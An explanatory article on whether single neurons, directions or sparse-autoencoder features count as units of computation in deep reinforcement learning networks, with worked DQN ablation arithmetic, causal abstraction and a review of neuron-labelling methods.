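# Whether Single Neurons or Features Are Units of Computation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks

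## How a deep Q-network computes an action

Deep reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a neural network by trial and reward. The network controls an agent, a program that acts in an environment (often a video game), and training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward. Nobody specifies in advance which parts of the screen matter. The trained weights are a long list of numbers, and reading them does not reveal how the agent plays.

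Researchers try to explain trained networks by describing what their parts do, for example that one neuron represents the ball's position and another represents how well the game is going. Such a description may identify a step in the network's computation or only something correlated with that step. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of the arithmetic that turns a screen into an action. The deep Q-network (DQN) is a good example to learn from because its last step is simple enough to calculate by hand.

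### States, actions and Q-values

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a separate DQN on each of 49 Atari 2600 games, using the same layers and settings for all of them. The agent reached more than 75% of a professional human tester's score on 29 of the games.

The state $s$, the network's input, is a stack of four recent frames, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The action $a$ is one setting of the joystick and button, and the games offer between 4 and 18 of them. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats it on the frames in between. The reward $r$ is the change in the game score. During training the researchers set every gain to +1 and every loss to −1, so these networks did not learn to distinguish small score changes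 from large ones.

The return is the total reward an agent collects in an episode. For training, Mnih and colleagues discounted future rewards, multiplying each by $\gamma = 0.99$ for every step of delay. A point that arrives 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37 points.

A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the discounted return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. The network computes a Q-value for every action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. It took a random action 5% of the time when the researchers measured scores, and more often in training so that it would explore.

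Mnih and colleagues give an example from Pong, the two-paddle tennis game. While the ball is still on its way to the agent's paddle, all the actions have values near 0.7, so their order hardly matters. A moment later "up" still has a high value, but "down" has fallen to −0.9 because moving down would now lose the point. The order of the Q-values determines what the agent does, while their overall level reflects how well the game is going, even when the actions have similar values.

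Training needs a number to compare each estimate with, and the true future return is unknown. Q-learning builds a substitute from the next step of play:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions $a'$ available there, and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the network's weights. If the game ended at that step, the target is $r$. Suppose the network estimated an action's value at 0.5, the action brought no reward, and the highest estimated value in the next state is 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, and training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between 0.5 and 0.792. Over many such updates, a reward comes to affect the estimates for the earlier actions that led to it.

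Training is prone to oscillate or diverge because the targets depend on the network's own weights. Mnih and colleagues reduced this instability by updating the older copy of the weights, $\theta^-$, only at intervals, and by training on random samples from a memory of the last million frames instead of on consecutive moments.

The target constrains only the network's outputs, so two networks could produce the same Q-values while distributing the computation very differently across their neurons.

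### The standard Atari network

From here on, a neuron means one scalar output of a layer after its nonlinearity. To compute it, the layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies the nonlinearity. The DQN's hidden layers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,x)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a hidden neuron is always zero or positive.

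The network of Mnih and colleagues has three convolutional layers, one dense hidden layer and an output layer. The output sizes below follow from the filter sizes and strides.

| Layer | Operation | Output | Number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | four grey frames | 84 × 84 × 4 | 28,224 |
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters of 8 × 8, stride 4, ReLU | 20 × 20 × 32 | 12,800 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters of 4 × 4, stride 2, ReLU | 9 × 9 × 64 | 5,184 |
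| Convolution 3 | 64 filters of 3 × 3, stride 1, ReLU | 7 × 7 × 64 | 3,136 |
| Dense | 512 weighted sums of all 3,136 values, ReLU | 512 | 512 |
| Output | one weighted sum per action, no ReLU | one per action | 4 to 18 |

A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. The stride is the distance between positions. All the neurons that share a filter make up a channel. The third convolutional layer has 64 channels, each with 49 neurons arranged in a 7 × 7 grid. Each neuron in this layer depends on a patch of 36 × 36 input pixels, so its place in the grid corresponds roughly to a place on the screen. "Unit" can mean a single neuron or a whole channel here, and a claim about a channel covers all 49 of its neurons.

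That correspondence ends in the dense layer, where each of the 512 neurons combines all 3,136 values, from every channel and position. This layer holds about 1.6 million of the network's roughly 1.7 million weights.

The output layer has one value per action so that a single forward pass computes all the Q-values. Earlier designs took the action as an input along with the state and needed a separate pass for each action. With one output per action, all the actions share every hidden layer and differ only in their weights and bias in the output layer.

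A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons, treated as one quantity. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A label is the description a researcher gives a neuron or direction, such as "ball near the paddle". A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of entries, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then label those entries, hoping they are easier to interpret than neurons. Ablation means replacing the activity of a chosen neuron, direction or set of them with an uninformative value and measuring what changes. The calculation that follows uses zero as that value.

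### What zeroing one neuron does to the Q-values

Write $h(s)$ for the list of 512 activations in the dense layer when the network receives state $s$. The last step is then

$$Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot h(s) + b_a = \sum_i w_{a,i}\,h_i(s) + b_a$$

where $w_a$ is the list of 512 weights for action $a$ and $b_a$ is its bias. Whatever the network has extracted from the screen reaches the output only through $h(s)$. Mnih and colleagues looked at this layer in an agent that had played two hours of Space Invaders, using t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a flat map and tends to keep neighbours together. Screens that looked alike mostly landed close together, as one would expect. But so did some screens that looked different and had similar expected reward. The map suggests that the layer organises states partly by value. It is a map of all 512 neurons taken together, though, and gives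 no reason to think that any one of them carries value alone.

Now set neuron $i$ to zero and leave everything else in the layer as it was. One term drops out of the sum, so $Q(s,a)$ changes by exactly

$$-\,w_{a,i}\,h_i(s)$$

The change is the product of how active the neuron was and how heavily the action weights it. If the ReLU already had the neuron at zero in this state, nothing changes, however large its weights. That is a real possibility in trained agents, as Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports for a 64-neuron dense layer in agents that played Pong. Norton counted a neuron as active if its average output exceeded 0.01. With ordinary training, 58 to 64 of the neurons were active. When the convolutional filters stayed at their random starting values, the count fell to between 1 and 3. (These agents used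 the DQN's convolutional layers but a different training method, PPO, which comes up below.)

A changed Q-value is not yet a changed action. The agent takes the highest value, so its action changes only if the order of the Q-values changes, and specifically only if some other action moves to the top. Let $a$ be the action the agent was going to take and $b$ a rival. Zeroing neuron $i$ puts $b$ ahead of $a$ when

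$$(w_{a,i} - w_{b,i})\,h_i(s) > Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$$

The size of the weights does not appear in this condition, only the difference between them.

A network with two neurons and two actions is enough to see this. Let $h = (2,1)$, with $w_{\text{left}} = (3,1)$ and $b_{\text{left}} = 0.5$, and with $w_{\text{right}} = (3,2)$ and $b_{\text{right}} = 0$. The values are

- left: 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 7.5
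- right: 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 0 = 8

and the agent goes right.

| Ablation | Q(left) | Q(right) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.5 | 8 | right |
| first neuron set to zero | 1.5 | 2 | right |
| second neuron set to zero | 6.5 | 6 | left |

Zeroing the first neuron lowers both values by 6. This neuron supplies most of each estimate, and a researcher who plotted its activity against the Q-values over many states might label it "value". But removing it would not change the action in any state, because it has the same weight for both actions. Zeroing the second neuron lowers the value of left by only 1 and of right by 2, and this changes the chosen action. Which neuron matters more depends on whether the question is about the network's estimates or the agent's behaviour, so an ablation result is hard to interpret unless the experimenter says which was measured.

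The same algebra shows that removing a direction $u$ of length 1 from the layer changes $Q(s,a)$ by $-(w_a \cdot u)(u \cdot h(s))$. Biases aside, the choice between right and left depends on the activity along $w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{left}}$. In the example, that difference is $(0,1)$, which happens to be the direction of the second neuron. With 512 neurons, the difference has 512 entries, and nothing in the Q-learning target pushes all but one of them to zero.

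The formula is exact only for the last hidden layer. The effect of ablating an earlier neuron passes through at least one more ReLU before it reaches the output. Suppose a dense neuron's weighted sum is 1, including a contribution of 3 from one convolutional neuron. Zeroing the convolutional neuron lowers the sum to −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the dense neuron's output falls by 1 instead of 3. The effect of ablating a neuron in an earlier layer therefore depends on the other neurons' activations at the time, and an experimenter has to run the network to find it.

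Not every network called a DQN has these layers. The first version, from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), had two convolutional layers and 256 dense neurons. The Ms. Pacman network in DuPlessie's *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* takes a single colour frame, includes a pooling layer (which shrinks the image between convolutions), and has two dense layers of 512 neurons before its nine outputs.

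Later variants change the last step. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six extensions of the DQN. One of them, the dueling network, splits the final layers into a stream for the value of the state and a stream for the relative advantage of each action, then adds the two results. In a plain dueling network, ablating a neuron in the value stream shifts every Q-value by the same amount, so it can never change the action. Another extension replaces each Q-value with a probability distribution over possible returns. The network then applies a further nonlinearity after its last weighted sum, so subtracting an ablated neuron's contribution to that sum no longer gives the change in Q. The full Rainbow agent uses both extensions, so even a neuron in its value stream can affect the choice of action.

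### How agents trained with PPO differ

Much of the evidence on neurons in game-playing agents comes from a different kind of network. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which trains the agent's policy directly. The policy assigns a probability to each action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities without using Q-values. In the Atari version, the network has a second output, a single number $V(s)$ that estimates the future return from state $s$ without specifying the next action.

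During training, the algorithm compares the rewards that followed an action with what $V(s)$ predicted. An update then makes the action more probable if it turned out better than predicted and less probable if it turned out worse. PPO adds a limit on each update. Once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction (20%, say) in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective. The agent does not use $V(s)$ after training, so an experimenter could delete the value output without changing how the agent plays.

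A DQN has no such spare part, since the numbers that estimate its future reward are the same numbers that rank its actions.

The PPO agent's policy output also gives each action a score that is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer plus a bias, but the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. If the two scores in the worked example were 7.5 for left and 8 for right, the agent would go right about 62% of the time. Zeroing the first neuron would not change this probability, but zeroing the second would lower it to about 38%. A small ablation can therefore slightly change how often the PPO agent takes each action without changing which action is most probable, whereas the DQN's action changes only when a different action gets the highest score.

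It also matters whether the two outputs use the same hidden neurons. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) typically used a convolutional network with one policy output, one value output and all other layers shared. Schulman and colleagues used the same policy architecture for their Atari experiments but kept two separate networks for simulated robots. According to *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020), sharing lets each objective benefit from features learned for the other, but it also lets the objectives interfere with each other, which separate networks prevent.

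In a shared network, a hidden neuron may feed the value output strongly and have nearly equal weights for every action. The label "value" would correctly describe what the neuron contributes to, but ablating it would barely change the agent's play. In a separate policy network, no neuron feeds a value output, so a neuron whose activity follows value must have been learned for another reason, perhaps because it helps choose actions. The agents in Norton's experiments have a policy output and a value output on top of shared layers. The agent in *Understanding RL Vision*, a convolutional network that PPO trained for around 2 billion timesteps on the platform game CoinRun, also produces both a value and a policy, from a single 64 × 64 image.

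## What it takes to be a unit of computation

A neuron can carry the label "value", deserve it, and still have no effect on what the agent does. Whether such a neuron is a unit of computation depends on what the phrase means. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "unit" for any single number that a network computes from its input. Their definition covers a neuron, a direction and an SAE feature, which is one entry in a sparse autoencoder's list together with the direction it adds to the reconstruction. It sets no condition on what the number does. Calling a neuron a unit of *computation* adds at least one of four claims:

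1. Fit: the label describes when the neuron is active.
2. Use: the network's output depends on the neuron.
3. Separability: changing the neuron changes one function and leaves the others alone.
4. Completeness: a set of such units, with their labels, accounts for the behaviour.

### How the four claims come apart

Establishing that a label fits a neuron is harder than it looks. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A common test is to show people the pictures that activate the neuron most and ask whether the label applies. "Pet" gets a perfect score, but so does "animal", because the test leaves out the animals that don't activate the neuron. A better measure divides the number of pictures where the neuron is active and the label applies by the number where at least one of these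 is true. "Pet" then scores 1 and "animal" 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures, and only five passed two basic checks for labels that are too broad or too narrow.

A neuron can fit its label without affecting the network's output. Suppose a neuron in a DQN's dense layer always equals the ball's height, but its output weights are zero for every action. Ablating it changes no Q-value. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it. Trained networks do contain such information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite language models that encode linguistic properties their training task does not require, and note that a unit's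 selectivity can be a poor guide to its importance.

Use does not bring separability with it either. Let $p$ be the ball's height and $q$ the closeness of an enemy, with $p \ge q \ge 0$ for now. Two neurons carry

$$h_1 = p + q, \qquad h_2 = p - q$$

and the network scores "up" as $h_1 + h_2$ and "fire" as $h_1 - h_2$. With $p = 5$ and $q = 1$, the neurons are at 6 and 4 and the scores are 10 and 2. If $p$ varies much more than $q$ in ordinary play, the label "ball's height" fits the first neuron well, and the network plainly uses that neuron. But zeroing it takes "up" from 10 to 4 and "fire" from 2 to −4. Any change to the first neuron alone affects both scores. Adding 1 to *both* neurons, by contrast, raises "up" to 12 and leaves "fire" at 2. In this network the separable part is the direction (1, 1), and neither neuron is separable.

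Suppose a neuron passes, with a label that fits and a nonzero weight for only one action. It contributes 2 points to that action's score of 42, and the other 511 neurons contribute the remaining 40. Everything the researcher claims about this neuron is true, but 40 of the 42 points are still unexplained.

Completeness is trivial if the labels aren't needed for prediction, because the full list of weights and activations is enough to predict everything the network does. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that, in a sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. A claim of completeness is interesting only when a few labelled quantities, and rules stated in terms of them, are enough to predict the network's behavior.

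### Why a ReLU singles out the neurons

Describing a layer's activity takes a set of axes, called a basis, and the neurons supply one. The argument that this basis is privileged, meaning that the network's own arithmetic picks it out, runs like this:

1. A ReLU acts on each neuron's weighted sum separately.
2. It therefore matters which axes the layer has. Take weighted sums of (1, −1). The ReLU gives (1, 0), and a quarter turn takes that to (0, 1). Turning first gives (1, 1), which the ReLU leaves alone.
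3. The only invertible linear changes that give the same result before and after a ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. Neither affects what a neuron can mean.
4. Each neuron has one threshold, so a quantity that needs its own threshold needs its own neuron.
5. Training therefore tends to put separate quantities on separate neurons.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) formally asks whether it is legitimate to analyse a layer neuron by neuron when its nonlinearity acts on one coordinate at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives a case where it would not be. The hidden layer of its first small model has no activation function, and the output depends on the weight matrix $W$ only through $W^\top W$. For any rotation $O$, $(OW)^\top(OW) = W^\top W$, so rotating the hidden layer leaves the output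 unchanged, and nothing about the model could favour its neurons over other directions. Putting a ReLU on the hidden layer removes this freedom to rotate, and a DQN has a ReLU on every hidden layer.

Steps 1 to 3 are mathematics. Step 4 is true but limited, since many quantities may not need a threshold, and step 5 is a guess about training. The network with $p$ and $q$ is consistent with the first three steps, even though neither of its neurons encodes the ball's height alone.

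*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) provides some evidence from supervised networks. Randomly rotating the representation in the early layers raised the error about as much as leaving those layers untrained, so the neuron axes matter. The paper also matched neurons across separately trained networks and measured how well the matched pairs correlated. If training put the same quantities on single neurons each time, trained networks should match better than random ones, but they matched worse except at the narrowest widths. This counts against a universal set of single-neuron units, though a particular network could still have its own.

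### Why a linear readout does not

The last step of a DQN points the other way. Take any invertible matrix $M$ and describe the layer by $Mh$ instead of $h$. Then

$$w \cdot h = w^\top M^{-1} M h = (M^{-\top}w)\cdot(Mh)$$

$M$ can rotate, stretch or shear the 512 axes in any way that loses no information, and every Q-value stays the same if the readout weights change to match. The original axes therefore have no special role in the readout.

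In the example, let $M$ replace the two neurons by half their sum and half their difference. The activity (6, 4) becomes (5, 1), the values of $p$ and $q$. The weights for "up" change from (1, 1) to (2, 0), and those for "fire" from (1, −1) to (0, 2), so each score now depends on only one coordinate. The same algebra applies further down the network, because every dense neuron first takes a weighted sum of the convolutional layer below, and its weights define a direction in that layer.

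The ReLU argument and the readout argument are compatible because the first is about how a layer produces its activity and the second is about how the next layer uses it. The readout equation does not make the neuron axes arbitrary, since a network described by $Mh$ would still have to apply its ReLUs along the old axes. The ReLU also does not make the next layer read neurons one at a time.

The difference appears when the enemy's closeness $q$ exceeds the ball's height $p$, for example when $p = 1$ and $q = 3$. The second neuron's sum is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the activity is (4, 0). The score for "up" is 4, but reading the direction (1, 1) as "ball's height" gives $2p = 2$. That label is exact only when the ReLUs pass their inputs unchanged. The description in terms of neurons is still exact here, but it has no short label.

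### Neurons, SAE features and subspaces

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* of a representation is the internal part that does the encoding, and the *content* is the external condition it encodes. Researchers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to mistake "the network represents the ball's height" for "some neuron is the ball's-height neuron". In the example, the content is the ball's height and the vehicle is the direction (1, 1), while the thresholds act on the two neurons. The unit of representation is therefore a direction. The unit of computation is a neuron if the term means the place where a nonlinear step happens, and a direction if it means the quantity that the next step takes as input.

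The best argument for neurons is that they are already part of the network, so nobody has to train a second model to find them. They also leave nothing out, and setting one to a chosen value is an unambiguous experiment. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite work that found neurons with recognisable meanings and changed a model's behaviour by manipulating them.

SAE features have the advantage that they can outnumber a layer's neurons. A layer with 512 neurons has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and there may be more than 512 things worth distinguishing in a game. If only a few are present at any moment, a larger set of overlapping directions can still represent them separately, and people often find these directions easier to interpret than neurons. But the set is not unique, because changing the autoencoder's settings changes how many features researchers find and may split one broad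 feature into several narrow ones.

A subspace, the set of all combinations of several directions, suits a quantity that takes more than one number to describe. A position on the screen, for example, needs two coordinates, and the choice of axes within that plane may be a matter of convenience. Hu, Jiang and colleagues report that, across independent training runs of sparse autoencoders, individual features can be unstable while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible.

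McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, provide evidence for a description at a still higher level. They trained recurrent networks to reverse lists of letters. An encoder compresses the list into one vector, and a decoder writes the reversed list from it. The researchers fitted an equation that approximates this vector from pairs of a letter and its position. When they gave the decoder the equation's vector instead, the output remained largely unchanged. They found the same in small feedforward networks and in large language models.

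A network can encode structure without any single neuron revealing it. For example, if A, B and C are written as 1, 2 and 3, the pair CA is the vector (3, 1). Rotating and stretching the space makes these numbers unreadable to a person, but a later layer can undo both changes with its weights.

### Causal abstraction

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. A biologist can treat a nerve cell's firing as a basic event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither account makes the other wrong. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Applied loosely, this standard could justify almost any label, but causal abstraction provides a strict version of it.

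Geiger and colleagues start with a low-level model $\mathcal{L}$, such as the network with its neurons as variables, and a high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ with a few labelled variables and rules connecting them. An *alignment* gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups, and a function that turns the group's values into a value of the high-level variable. Some low-level variables may belong to no group. Together these functions form a translation $\tau$ from states of $\mathcal{L}$ to states of $\mathcal{H}$, and they also determine which intervention $\omega(i)$ on $\mathcal{H}$ corresponds to an intervention $i$ on $\mathcal{L}$. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every $i$ that has a counterpart,

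$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

where "Solve" gives the values that all the variables settle on. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the high-level model.

The rule against overlap seems to exclude directions, since $p$ and $q$ both involve both neurons. Geiger and colleagues deal with this by changing the coordinates, without losing information, before they form the groups. Their example computes the logical AND of two inputs using two intermediate values, obtained by rotating the inputs by 20°. The input (1, 0) gives about 0.94 and −0.34, so neither intermediate value is a copy of an input. Rotating back gives a model with one variable per input, and a theorem in the paper guarantees that such a re-description correctly predicts the effect of every corresponding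 intervention.

In the two-neuron example, the high-level model has variables for height and closeness. The score for "up" is twice the height, and the score for "fire" is twice the closeness. Setting the height to 7 corresponds to moving the neurons from (6, 4) to (8, 6). The scores become 14 and 2, as both the high-level and neuron-level models predict, so both descriptions are right. The high-level model is wrong, however, for inputs where $q$ exceeds $p$.

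Geiger and colleagues define a graded version for imperfect cases. It requires a measure of similarity between outcomes, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. The example's high-level model would score perfectly if all the test inputs had distant enemies and worse if some did not, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs and interventions were used. Researchers can also learn an alignment by training, but this has its own pitfalls.

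### The Donkey Kong transistor

These criteria are easiest to test on a machine whose workings nobody disputes. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502. This chip is nearly identical to the processor in the Atari console whose games Mnih and colleagues used. The simulation, which reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors, ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, with nobody playing.

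The researchers damaged one transistor at a time by holding its input high, which left it permanently on. They counted a game as broken if the system never drew its first frame.

| Effect of the damage | Transistors |
|---|---|
| no game lost | 1,565 |
| all three games lost | 1,560 |
| two games lost | 200 |
| one game lost | 186 |

The transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of a circuit that adds two bits, that are not specific to any game. A researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might still conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors", a conclusion Jonas and Kording call grossly misleading. If one game fails to start without a given transistor and two others start normally, those results are unlikely to predict what a fourth game would do.

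This result is uncomfortable because the wrong label had so much evidence. The game does depend on the transistor, so the claim of use is true. Separability also seems to hold, because the damage spares the other games. But the experiment divided the chip's work into games, while the chip's design divides it into fetching instructions, adding, and storing numbers in registers. Testing separability against the wrong list of functions can give a clear result with a false label. The first frame is also a coarse measure, and a transistor stuck off might break different games from one stuck on. Jonas and Kording suggest that damaging transistors would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the processor was executing.

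Matching the activity of transistors to a variable worked no better. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, though none of the five that the paper displays is directly related to that brightness. Analyzing all the transistors together yielded six patterns of joint activity, some of which matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal. Although these signals are real, recovering them did little to explain how the chip processes information, so moving from single parts to populations does not by itself fix the problem.

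The study does not show that single parts are the wrong units, though. A transistor is a good unit, and a researcher could correctly label one "part of a one-bit adder". A trained network also differs from a chip designed by a small team, and results from the chip do not show how often researchers mislabel neurons.

### What recent proposals require

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know (the estimand), the interventions that would reveal it, and the set of hypotheses they cannot tell apart with their evidence (the equivalence class). Their main example is a language model that refuses some requests. If a layer's activity predicts refusal, refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects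 refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal. By the same standard, a label that predicts when an SAE feature is active is evidence that the label fits the feature, but not that the network uses the feature. The readout equation gives an example of an equivalence class, since researchers using Q-values alone cannot distinguish $h$ from any $Mh$ with matching weights.

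Hu, Jiang and colleagues set out principles that overlap with these and deal more fully with what a part does. They would treat the choice of neuron, feature or subspace as a hypothesis to test against nearby alternatives. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers can still decode task variables from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons. Hu, Jiang and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch disrupts singing immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region. The sudden silencing upset downstream circuits, so its immediate effect was a poor guide to what the region itself does. To establish a role, a researcher has to say what operation the part performs and predict which downstream quantities will change and which will not. The last two principles concern how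 the parts depend on one another and which aspects of the explanation still hold when conditions change, such as in a new training run.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, offer a formal definition instead. A layer's activity $m$ should be a sum of a few basic vectors,

$$m = D\delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 \le K$$

where the columns of $D$ are the candidate units and at most $K$ of the coefficients in $\delta$ are nonzero. The units must also be distinct enough that no other combination could be mistaken for the right one. A sufficient condition is that the largest overlap between any two is below $1/(2K-1)$. If five units can be active together, for example, the overlap must stay under 1/9. The paper scores *fidelity* by how well the units reconstruct the activity, and *stability* by how much of the set meets the overlap condition.

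In the language models Hu, Cao and colleagues tested, neurons had high fidelity but low stability, while existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) features had higher stability but lower fidelity. A new type of SAE did well on both, with stability above 98 out of 100 in all eight combinations of model and dataset, which included image generators. The neurons' high fidelity is nearly guaranteed because they are the coordinates used to represent the activity. Their low stability depends on how overlap is measured. Neuron axes are perpendicular, so they have no overlap under the ordinary dot product and would pass the stability test for any $K$. Hu, Cao and colleagues instead use a product derived from the model's activity because, they argue, it better reflects which representations can be told apart.

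The definition covers only representation. None of its conditions involves an intervention, so a set of vectors could satisfy it even if later layers gave some of those vectors zero weight.

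## Single neurons and the labels given to them

Researchers usually label a neuron in an agent by recording its activity while the agent plays and looking for something in the game that correlates with it. A well-known early example is the agent that DeepMind trained in 2018 to play Capture the Flag, a first-person game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. The researchers found individual neurons that became active when an opponent took the agent's flag, or when a teammate was carrying one. Such correlations show that a label fits a neuron's activity, but they don't show that the agent uses that activity. The labels are easy to believe because a person describing the game would mention the same events.

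### Finding a label

The simplest way to label a neuron is to sort the recorded frames by its activity and look at the top twenty or so. If the ball is near the paddle in all of them, the neuron gets the label "ball near the paddle". This is less reliable in a game than in a collection of photographs, because consecutive states look almost identical. A DQN playing Atari sees about 15 states per second, so the top twenty may all come from little more than a second of play. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) lists three assumptions that striking examples encourage: that the examples are typical of what activates the neuron, that the neuron handles some well-defined part of the task, and that the neuron is representative of the whole network. Looking at more frames can test only the first assumption.

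Frames give a label but no number. A common selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues used for image classifiers in 2018, compares a neuron's average activity in its preferred condition, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average over the other conditions, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

For a ReLU neuron, this index ranges from 0 to 1. It doesn't depend on the overall scale of the neuron's activity or on its outgoing weights. A neuron that averages 3 when the ball is near the top of the screen and 1 otherwise scores 0.5, and so does a neuron that averages 0.03 and 0.01 under the same conditions. If both were in a DQN's last hidden layer and had equal outgoing weights, zeroing the first would change the Q-values 100 times as much as zeroing the second.

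Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, use a score that makes the candidate labels compete. They compute the mutual information between neuron $i$ and concept $j$, which measures how much the neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present. Then they find $p_{ij}$, the share of all neurons that carry at least as much information about that concept, and define

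$$S_{ij} = -\log p_{ij}, \qquad \text{selectivity}_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{\sum_c S_{ic}}$$

A neuron in the top 1% for one concept and exactly in the middle for two others has a selectivity of 4.61/(4.61 + 0.69 + 0.69), or 0.77. If the researcher adds seven more concepts for which the neuron is in the middle, the score falls to 0.42, although nothing about the neuron has changed. The ranking also gives the top neuron for each concept the highest possible $S_{ij}$, however little information that neuron carries.

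Knauer and Rodner applied the score to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They used hospital emergency records as the data and diagnostic codes as the concepts. Most neurons were not selective for any code, and the highest selectivity was 0.73. For each of four prediction tasks, they picked the neuron-code pair with the best combination of scores, and two of the four pairs were statistically significant. The strongest result paired a neuron with congenital malformations, but the inputs most informative about that neuron's activity were past intensive-care admissions, heart rate and hypothyroidism, so it is hard to say what the neuron encodes.

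### Labels built from logical formulas

A neuron may also follow a combination of conditions that nobody thought to list. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, search for such combinations automatically. They trained DQNs to play Blackjack and to land a simulated spacecraft, and a PPO agent on a version of the landing task with continuous controls. The hidden layers have 64 neurons each. The procedure goes like this:

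1. Write a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as "the player's cards add up to 17" or "the left leg is touching the ground".
2. Record the neurons of the second hidden layer on 10,000 states. Count a neuron as on when its activity is above zero, and drop neurons that are on in 5% of states or fewer.
3. Join concepts with AND, OR and NOT into formulas of up to five concepts, keeping the ten best formulas at each stage.
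4. Give the neuron the formula that fits best. If $A$ is the set of states where the neuron is on and $C$ the set where the formula is true, the fit is the Jaccard similarity $|A \cap C| / |A \cup C|$.

The same measure separated "pet" from "animal" in the earlier example of the dogs and the cat. In Blackjack the player either takes another card ("hit") or stops ("stick"). The table lists five neurons from the Blackjack network and their weights to the two action values. The last column shows the difference between the two weights.

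| Neuron | Label | Jaccard | Weight to stick | Weight to hit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | player has 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.371 | 0.157 | 0.214 |
| 13 | player has 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.811 | −0.352 | −0.459 |
| 17 | dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.195 | −0.083 | −0.112 |
| 6 | player does not have 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.078 | −0.189 | 0.267 |
| 60 | player has 20 or 21 without a usable ace, dealer shows 10 | 0.60 | −0.148 | −0.268 | 0.120 |

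The labels are readable, and most of them correspond to distinctions that a Blackjack player would make, but the scores need a baseline. Neuron 6 scores 0.89 for a condition that is true of most hands. If 11% of the sampled hands were 9, 10 or 11, a neuron that was on for every hand would also score 0.89. The search tries many formulas for each neuron, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how well the best-fitting formulas match states not used in the search, or how well the same search does on an untrained network.

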